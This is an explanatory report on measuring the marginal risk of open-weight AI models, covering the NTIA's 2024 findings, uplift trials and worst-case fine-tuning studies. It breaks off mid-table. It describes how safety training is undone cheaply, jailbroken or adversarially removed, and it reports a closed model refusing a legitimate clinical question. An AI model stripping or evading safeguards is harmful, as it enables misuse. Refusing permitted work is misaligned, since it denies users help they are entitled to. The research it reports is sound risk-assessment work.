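# Measuring the marginal risk of open model weights since the NTIA's 2024 report

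## What did the NTIA ask, and how did it define marginal risk?

The marginal risk of an open-weight AI model is the risk with the model's release minus the risk without it, measured against a stated baseline such as internet search or the models people can already use. The idea became central to US debates on AI policy in 2023 and 2024, when companies such as Meta and Mistral were publishing capable language models for anyone to download and officials had to decide whether to stop them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, published its report on the question in July 2024. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* found too little evidence to justify restrictions, did not rule out future ones, and advised the government to monitor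 the risks.

### What changes when the weights are public

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine its output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people send requests through a website or an API, which accepts requests from other software. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

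*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) names five properties that distinguish open-weight models. Its 25 authors come from universities, companies and nonprofits, and NTIA uses much of the same vocabulary.

Open weights widen access, sometimes further than the developer meant. Meta offered its first LLaMA model in March 2023 only to researchers who accepted a licence, but somebody soon leaked the weights. Users can also customize the model, for example by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning costs very little compared with training from scratch. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing bill for Meta's Llama 2 family at around $6 million, while NTIA, in its *Public Safety* chapter, cites researchers who undid the safety training of one member of that family for less than $200. Users can run the model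 on their own machines, which matters to a hospital or a bank that cannot send its records to an outside company. The developer cannot recall the copies. Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. The developer also cannot see, by default, what anyone is doing with the model.

Closed models can also be misused. People bypass their safeguards with carefully worded prompts ("jailbreaking"), and some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API. But the developer of a closed model can still filter requests and shut off an account. The largest open-weight models differ less from closed models in this respect, because their users more often rent data-centre hardware, and a company that hosts models for others knows which ones it is hosting.

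### From an executive order to three conditions

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, in October 2023. In Section 4.6, he told the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public, through NTIA, on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and then to report back to the president on their benefits, risks and possible policy. NTIA requested comments in February 2024, received 332 replies, held two public events and published its report that July.

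A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The order defines a dual-use foundation model more narrowly, as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters (here, weights) and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that meets these criteria still qualifies if it has safeguards against such uses. NTIA acknowledged in its *Recommendations* chapter that the size criterion had become outdated. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with eight billion parameters, was too small to qualify but beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks.

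NTIA's *Background* chapter defines marginal risk as the additional risk that widely available weights introduce compared with closed models or other technologies, and marginal benefit as the additional benefit. Hardly any commenters seem to have objected. Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology all asked for this kind of analysis, as did the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which cited Kapoor's group. NTIA wanted the comparison because without it, the government might put stricter rules on open weights than on other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. The agency added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open-weight model.

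It then tightened the definition considerably. A risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions together:

1. The risk is greater when the weights of a dual-use foundation model are widely available than when they are not. Anything that arises equally from open and closed models drops out.
2. The risk is greater than the risk from non-AI technology, search engines included, and from AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
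3. The risk comes from models whose weights developers will release in the future, over and above the weights already in circulation.

NTIA tied the third condition mostly to proposals for restricting weights. A restriction cannot remove copies that people already have, so it can be justified only if the next models are substantially more dangerous than those already released. The condition matters much less for a measure such as better email filtering.

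### One release, three baselines

The size of the marginal risk depends on what the new model is compared with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 2% chance of success with internet search alone, 3% with a closed model whose safeguards are working, 5% with the best open-weight model already released, and 6% with a new open-weight model that a developer is about to publish.

| Baseline | Chance at baseline | Chance with the new model | Marginal risk |
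|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search alone | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| Safeguarded closed model | 3% | 6% | 3 points |
| Best open-weight model already out | 5% | 6% | 1 point |

Analysts in this example can agree on every measurement and still report different effects, one saying that the release triples the attacker's chances and another that it raises them by a fifth. NTIA's rule requires all three differences to be positive, which means the new model has to beat the strongest alternative. The relevant figure for deciding whether to stop this particular release is therefore 1 point.

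That figure also depends on when the model is released. If a rival publishes an equally capable open-weight model a week earlier, the marginal risk of the second release falls to zero, while the absolute risk, the attacker's 6% chance of success, stays the same. A series of releases that each add one point could still add up to a large rise, which is one objection to the method. The chance of success per attacker is also only part of the risk. Wider access may bring in more attackers, and a fuller calculation would multiply the chance by the number of attempts and by the damage each success does.

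In practice, nobody knew the four percentages, and NTIA thought the last was especially hard to get. The agency wrote that most research on model capabilities uses models that have already been released. This research can establish the baseline, but it can't measure in advance what a future release will add, except where it helps predict that model's capabilities. So, unless research and monitoring changed, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after a model with the worrying capability had been released. The developer of a closed model could still fix the problem, but it may be too late for open weights because the developer cannot take them back. In a passage quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), NTIA also wrote that quantifying marginal risks and benefits would remain "extremely difficult" even with perfect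 knowledge of how models will perform.

### Six steps, one misuse at a time

NTIA's conditions settle what counts as marginal risk without telling a researcher how to look for it. Kapoor and colleagues had proposed a procedure in February 2024, adapting the threat modelling that computer-security specialists use. An analyst takes one kind of misuse and works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, who that someone is and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency are different threats.
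2. Establish the existing risk, without open-weight models. Phishing and disinformation are older than language models.
3. Describe the existing defences, technical and legal, such as spam filters or laws against distributing certain images.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given steps 2 and 3. An open-weight model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds little. A flood of new material that overwhelms the police adds a lot.
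5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, including with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In the fourth step, the usual baseline is the world as it stands, but the analyst may choose another, such as a hypothetical release of the same model through an API. In that case, Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed release is safer; its safeguards need examining too.

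Kapoor's group worked through two cases, the first of which was automated vulnerability detection, or using software to find exploitable flaws in other software. Attackers had long had tools for this, such as Metasploit, a free kit for testing how a system withstands a break-in. Defenders use the same tools, pay outsiders to report bugs, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose the whole system. The group knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at this with an open-weight model. Sellers on the dark web advertised AI products for the purpose, but it was unclear whether these ran on open weights. Closed models had no obvious advantage. Programmers routinely look for bugs, so a developer that monitors use will struggle to tell attack from defence. When the group gave the same flawed code to ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2, both found the flaw.

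They judged the marginal risk low, and thought defenders stood to gain because they have better access to their own systems. But they were surveying other people's work, and finding no evidence of an effect is weaker than measuring no effect. Their judgment also depends on large assumptions, which they set out in the sixth step: that defenders will keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence will not change dramatically as models improve.

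Kapoor's group reached the opposite conclusion in the second case, which concerned sexual images altered or generated without the consent of the person shown. It called the marginal risk considerable and pointed to several real incidents with clear harm. People had long made such images, first with Photoshop and then with face-swapping programs. By 2020, one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women using techniques that predate foundation models. Open-weight image generators added to the risk because users could tune them to depict a particular person, and once someone had shared a tuned version, people with no technical skill could use it. Developers of closed image models can at least enforce limits on such requests.

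Defence also looked hard. Many of these generators run on a phone or laptop, so keeping them out of circulation was no longer feasible. The remaining options were to target the versions made specifically for abuse and the places where people share the images, but neither was certain to work on anonymous or encrypted services.

NTIA's conditions would lead to a different conclusion in this second case. Kapoor's group compared open-weight image generators with Photoshop and with closed models and found a demonstrated harm. Under a strict reading of NTIA's rule, much of that harm would not count. Many image generators have fewer than 10 billion parameters, which is a problem for the second condition, and the models behind the abuse have already been released, which is a problem for the third. A new image generator of about the same quality would then add almost no marginal risk, even though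 image abuse is among the best-documented harms from open weights. NTIA considered image abuse elsewhere in its work, but its formal test is much narrower than the everyday question of whether open weights have made something worse.

Kapoor's group also graded seven earlier studies against the six steps, one for each of seven kinds of misuse. The studies were Hazell (2023) on spear phishing (fraud by personalized email), Seger and colleagues (2023) on cyberattacks (among other risks), Musser (2023) on disinformation, Gopal and colleagues (2023) on pandemic pathogens, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) on scams with cloned voices, Lakatos (2023) on sexual images made without consent, and Thiel and colleagues (2023) on child sexual abuse material.

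| Study | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazell | full | partial | absent | absent | partial | absent |
| Seger and colleagues | partial | absent | partial | absent | partial | absent |
| Musser | full | partial | absent | absent | partial | full |
| Gopal and colleagues | full | absent | partial | absent | absent | absent |
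| Ovadya and Whittlestone | full | partial | partial | partial | partial | full |
| Lakatos | full | partial | absent | partial | partial | absent |
| Thiel and colleagues | full | full | full | full | full | full |

Six of the seven studies fully described the threat. Evidence of marginal risk matters most for policy, but four studies had none and two had only some. Musser, for instance, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not analyse the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor's group expected to be the larger expense. Only Thiel and colleagues covered everything. They had a measured baseline, with less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined being photorealistic and computer-generated, and they could trace most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight models.

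Kapoor's group did not limit its review to studies that compared open models with something else, so some studies lost marks on a question they were not designed to answer. A gap means that the study alone cannot show that open weights have increased the risk. The group says that such a gap does not make a study flawed.

In the example with the most at stake, Gopal and colleagues at MIT reported that an open-weight model could supply information relevant to obtaining pandemic pathogens, and they advised against the spread of model weights. They did not check what the people using the model could have found online. In a blog post with the same title as their own paper, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues called this a cautionary tale because the RAND Corporation and OpenAI had since made that comparison and found no significant advantage over the internet. Both had run uplift studies, which measure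 how much better people do a task with AI than with another resource. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues also warned that low marginal risk today does not prove low marginal risk later.

The procedure's designers acknowledge its limits. It covers only known kinds of deliberate misuse, so it does not address unforeseen dangers, and they excluded AI takeover scenarios. It also does not weigh risks against benefits, so a completed analysis can inform a decision about release but is not enough to decide it.

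### What NTIA found and advised

NTIA's 2024 findings apply to the models available at the time. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift over information already on the internet. This claim is firmer than the text around it. A few paragraphs earlier, the agency had said that the comparison between open-weight models, closed models and search engines "remains unclear", and the claim's footnote cites no supporting study and includes a possible counterexample (AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures). NTIA expected that this could change, particularly with models trained on confidential or specially curated data, or with much better reasoning over many steps. It also observed that information may not be the main obstacle, since making a weapon takes materials, equipment and skill.

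The NTIA found the marginal risk for cyberattacks unclear and thought it probably varied with the kind of attack and the attacker's skill. Hacking tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, so open-weight models might only continue that trend, and some hackers might not change methods that already worked. The agency expected any noticeable near-term effect to be in phishing and other forms of deception.

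The NTIA concluded that the evidence did not show that restrictions were appropriate, or that they never would be. It chose to monitor open weights rather than restrict them or simply accept or promote openness. It also argued that an immediate ban would cut off the research needed to find out whether a ban was justified.

Under the NTIA's plan, the government would first collect evidence through audits, research and a list of specific risks. Each risk would have indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and possible responses prepared in advance. The government would then evaluate the evidence against those thresholds, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It might ban a model's release or allow access only through a hosted service, but the NTIA expected that measures further downstream, such as controls on physical materials, would often be the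 better remedy.

The most useful idea in the plan is NTIA's "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. It partly addresses the problem of late evidence, because officials can test the closed model now and treat the result as a forecast for open weights. This is why NTIA wanted audits of closed models in a programme about open ones. The forecast helps only if closed models stay far enough ahead to give a government time to notice and respond. NTIA acknowledged that the US government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

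In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the source of NTIA's plan. On August 4, 2026, the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing models. According to unnamed insiders cited in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), developers of closed US models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities volunteer them under it for government testing before release. The insiders said that US open-weight models are exempt at first but may face review if their capabilities jump. The White House had still not published the framework in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

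## What does AI add beyond search engines and existing tools?

Under NTIA's second condition, a marginal risk has to exceed the risk from search engines and other non-AI technology. Researchers measure that difference with uplift studies. When NTIA wrote in 2024 that no model offered uplift for weapons beyond what was already on the internet, the best-known experiments were small and used models from 2023. Much larger experiments published in 2026 show that AI helps beginners a great deal with questions on a screen. The evidence that AI helps more beginners complete laboratory work is much weaker, partly because so few complete it at all.

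### How an uplift study is built

In an uplift study, participants stand in for a particular kind of threat actor. Most studies use novices, because the usual fear is that AI will let many more people attempt something that used to take years of training. But "novice" is a loose term. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) required participants planning a hypothetical biological attack to have passed at least one college-level course in the life sciences but not to have finished a degree in the field.

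The researchers then randomly assign people to groups, so that the groups should differ, on average, only in the tools they may use. The control group gets the internet without AI, a restriction that researchers now have to enforce because search engines put AI answers above their results. The other group usually gets both the internet and AI, so the difference between the groups' results shows what AI adds to ordinary research.

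Researchers can't let participants carry out a real attack, so they score a substitute, such as exam questions, a written plan graded by experts, or harmless laboratory work that uses some of the same skills. They also have to decide how large a difference matters. Gupta and colleagues, of Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights, set this threshold in advance. They counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan with AI from the start and when they used AI to improve a plan they already had.

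The number of participants limits how small an effect a study can detect. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. When power is low, a finding of "no significant difference" may only mean that the study was too small.

RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* was one of two studies that shaped the debate in early 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, either with the internet alone or with the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. Expert graders found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Gupta and colleagues cite a p-value of 0.64, which means that if the models had made no difference, a gap at least this large would still have turned up about 64% of the time.

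OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI supplied a research version of the model with weaker safeguards, while RAND's teams used public models and ran into refusals, so even these two studies are not fully comparable.

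### Large gains on a screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much bigger effect. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks relevant to weapons. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those in the AI group could switch among several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

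Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes with failures and makes the effect look somewhat larger than it is. AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, slightly more than triple.

AI gave novices a large gain on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens. They scored 10% with the internet and 41% with AI, while expert biologists without AI scored 31%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

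The models often did even better on their own. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49%, while the novices they assisted scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some participants trusted the models too little. An uplift study measures a person and a model together, so someone who uses the model badly lowers the result. The novices' scores are therefore a poor upper limit on how much the same models could help a more skilful user.

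AI brought no gain on one set of tasks, a long virology problem on which the AI group scored 53% and the controls 58%. The researchers had handed every participant the key scientific paper, and they think this removed much of the advantage that AI gives in finding it. If they are right, AI adds less for a person who already has a good source. (They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so not much should rest on this result.)

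Ten participants, all from non-scientific backgrounds, answered the study's written questions. The researchers alternated them between working with AI and without it. The lack of randomization is a weakness, though the effect is probably too large to be explained by that alone. Ten people is also a small sample for claims about novices in general.

### Little difference in the laboratory

AI models' high scores on biology tests had worried people before anyone ran a large laboratory trial. By early 2025, o3 was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Those questions didn't measure whether a novice could turn that knowledge into a working experiment. Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested this directly between June and August 2025.

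*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, attempting five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. Nobody gave them protocols or showed them how to use the equipment. Researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to AI and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

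The main outcome, which the researchers had registered beforehand, was finishing all three core tasks. Four people with AI managed it and five without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rate for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
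| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of the gaps was statistically significant across all 153 people. The gap in cell growing came closest, and it was significant among the 128 who attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. On the other tasks, people with AI tended to get further even where they were no more likely to finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for work that depends so much on watching someone do it.

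Only nine people finished, so the gap between 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it is weak evidence that AI has no effect or hinders people. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

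Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and recruited accordingly. Because so few participants finished, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Such a doubling would mean about 12% of novices finishing instead of 7%, which would matter if many people were trying.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least somewhat. The upper end of the interval makes a very large effect unlikely for these models and these users. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the 1.42 applies to a single task rather than the whole workflow.

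### Was hands-on skill the barrier?

The contrast between the two studies may be due to tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. If a lack of it was the main barrier, the laboratory result is reassuring, because a better chatbot would not remove that barrier.

Hong and colleagues give other reasons why test scores might overstate how much AI helps a novice. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem.

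A later reanalysis points to a simpler problem, bad advice from the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), who work with RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, reviewed chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA-assembly task. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. An AI model should be good at this kind of reasoning problem.

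According to the notebooks, only 29 people in the AI group began their last attempt with both the right pieces and a workable method. Twelve of them completed the task, a success rate of 41% at the hands-on step. The original count implied a rate of 21% (12 of 56) because it included everyone who had ordered the right materials, 56 of the 60 people who ordered any. Many of those 56 had ordered several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

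This weakens, but does not rule out, the case that hands-on skill was the main barrier. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed. Those 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, so 41% may overstate how many of the others would have succeeded with such a plan. Rodriguez and colleagues treat the figure as an upper estimate, and they did the recount only for the AI group in one task. Still, many of the failures happened before the bench work began, when better advice could have changed the outcome.

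That matters because models get better at such advice much faster than beginners gain manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. They think a new trial with these models could show more uplift. They tested the models' advice, not novices using it in a laboratory, so this is a forecast, but it makes the 2025 result a weak guide to what current models can do.

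### Attack planning and hacking

The largest planning study, by Gupta and colleagues, had 527 participants spread across biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological scenarios. It compared a model Amazon had not yet released with ordinary internet search. Only the radiological plans met the study's test for material uplift. In biology, expert graders rated 19% of the AI-assisted cases as containing expert-level instruction, yet the plans were not materially better. Because the test required a sizeable gain on both comparisons and each group had roughly 45 people, the finding of "no material uplift" in biology does not rule out a smaller effect.

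People with some university training in biology may be a more important group to study than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that they could gain more from AI because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Results in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on its safety tests, are consistent with this. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on planning tasks with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, a significant difference, though even their best plans were not fully viable. The tasks did not test laboratory work, and there are still no good trials of experts in the lab.

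The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a randomized trial on cyberattacks with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked the participants, half of whom had AI, to complete three chains of attack from beginning to end. The differences between the groups in completing a whole chain were mostly not significant. However, almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI, so, as in the Active Site trial, there was little room for a difference to show.

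On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for participants with technical skills. Novices gained most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. If that pattern holds up, AI could increase the number of attackers. Comparing success rates among people already recruited would mostly miss this effect.

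### From the internet baseline to open weights

These trials compare AI with the internet, not open-weight models with closed ones, so they can't show what releasing the weights adds. The Active Site trial unintentionally comes closest. It used closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous content) switched off, and people who run open-weight models on their own computers can also do without such filters. Unlike those users, however, the trial's participants could not retrain the models, a possibility that worst-case testing of open models tries to account for.

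Evidence on how much safeguards slow people down is mixed. Nearly 90% of the AI users in the study by Zhang and colleagues gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. In the cyber trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. If a closed model's safeguards barely slow anyone, an equally capable open-weight model adds little risk beyond it, but only because the closed model was not very safe. A developer can also improve a closed model's safeguards after a bad result. When Amazon found radiological uplift, it trained the model further and updated its content moderation, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

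A few developers now compare models with each other. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of Beam, the company's first open-weight model, in which 20 people with no scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi user's 56 points made up about 85% of that group's total.

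Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The novices' low scores are somewhat reassuring, but the trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift over the internet. It was also far too small to rank the two models. It does illustrate the gap between a model's test score and a usable plan. Beam scored 61% on the human-pathogen test, about twice the 31% that Reflection AI uses as its expert reference, but nine of the ten novices who worked with it scored zero.

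A better comparison of open and closed models would randomly assign more people to one or the other. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, piloted that design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants used one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. The task was unrelated to misuse, but the method would also work for studying misuse, ideally with an added group that had only internet access.

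A harder problem is that new models can come out before a trial ends. In a METR (2026) post, one of the Active Site trial's authors says that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The author proposes running such trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies use in between. But the proposal depends on being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a trial turns out badly. The author therefore limits it to releases that developers can reverse, at least to a meaningful degree, which excludes open-weight releases.

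## What do open weights add beyond closed models and weights already released?

NTIA counted only the risk that open weights add beyond closed models and the open weights already released. People who want AI's help with an attack can already use both, so comparing a new model with internet search alone can't settle whether to release it. By late 2026, testers could measure the capabilities of open-weight models fairly well, and usually found them about as good as the closed models of three to eight months earlier. They knew much less about how much harm the safeguards on closed models prevent, and therefore about how much risk comes from losing those safeguards.

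### Capability, safeguards and permanence

A new open-weight model can add risk by doing something harmful that no available model can do. It can also add risk by doing what closed models already do, but without their filters and monitoring. Because the developer can't withdraw the weights, the model stays available even if someone later discovers a danger that testers missed.

An open-weight model can add risk even when it is weaker than a closed model, because its safeguards can be removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed model can complete 80 of 100 attack tasks but its safeguards block 60 of them, leaving the attacker with 20. An open-weight model that can complete 50, including the same 20, gives the attacker 30 more. If the closed model's safeguards block only 20 tasks, the attacker already has 60, and the open-weight model may add nothing. Even if the closed model answers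 everything, its monitoring may deter an attacker who fears getting caught, and an open-weight model can be run without that monitoring.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US closed models did. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easy misuse is, since people who run their own copy can remove the refusals.

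Safeguards on closed models are also imperfect, as the trials with novices showed, and they sometimes block legitimate users. Constantinides and Quick (2026), in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, put a legitimate question about preparing clinical samples to six models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, gave it 75%. He gave 85% to the best answers from two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One question isn't enough to rank the models, but the refusal shows how a closed model can be less useful in practice than its capabilities suggest.

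The permanence of a release matters most when something changes afterward. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* (2026), the successor to GLM-5.2, reports a rise from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploit building. The two models share the same base model, so all of the improvement came from further training. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only two months after releasing GLM-5.2. It had a developer's resources, but anyone else with enough skill and computing power could have tried something similar with the GLM-5.2 weights. An evaluation on release day can therefore miss much of what a model will eventually be able to do.

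### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI made the clearest attempt at a full comparison before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, on August 5, 2025. Developers had usually reported how often a new model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates describe only the released version, which an attacker can alter. They adversarially trained one version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

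The closed baseline was OpenAI's o3, and the open baselines were the Chinese models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by evading its safeguards. Because this assumes that closed safeguards give no protection, the comparison measures the difference in capability and leaves out any risk from losing the safeguards.

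| Biology test | Adversarial gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models already released |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | Lower | Significantly above all three |
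| Average of four tests by SecureBio | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |

The one-point lead over o3 deserves little weight, because OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers a slightly different version, has o3 ahead on that test as well. The card also compares the models with PhD scientists. On tacit knowledge, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%. On published lab procedures, none reached the median expert's 42%, and on unpublished ones, none reached the 80th-percentile expert's 36.4%.

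In cybersecurity, the adversarial version of gpt-oss scored three points below o3 on professional-level hacking challenges. On simulated network attacks, every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3 in these tests because even the best released models were well below OpenAI's threshold for concern. The study therefore compares gpt-oss with both closed models and existing open weights only in biology.

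OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither adversarial version reached "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing what open models could do. They write that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

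When OpenAI began its study of gpt-oss, the main open rival was DeepSeek R1. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the study, and OpenAI says these newer models were advanced enough that gpt-oss no longer stood out, so some of its marginal risk disappeared before the study ended.

OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same adversarial training, and mostly tested them without the web browser that its own model used. That probably exaggerates what gpt-oss adds. But the adversarial training may not have brought out everything the model can do. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools and a fairly small set of training data, and their cyber training barely improved the scores. Z.ai's later success with GLM-5.3 involved a different model, but it is a reason not to assume that one unsuccessful attempt shows the most a model can do. OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel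 Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent.

Even a perfect benchmark comparison would not measure how many people would attempt an attack or how much harm they would do. Two models with the same score may also differ in how many people can use them. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which makes it easier to run privately than a model that needs several. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could matter and that they considered only test scores.

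### How far behind are open models?

Testers often express the gap between open and closed models as a lag. They find the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and count the months between the two releases. In 2024, commenters told NTIA that open models were six to eighteen months behind.

Most newer estimates are at or below the bottom of that range. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). CAISI tested both general ability and hacking, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the result of an earlier CAISI test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from several hacking benchmarks. The most recent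 figures are from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which compares general capability on December 3.

| Estimate by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
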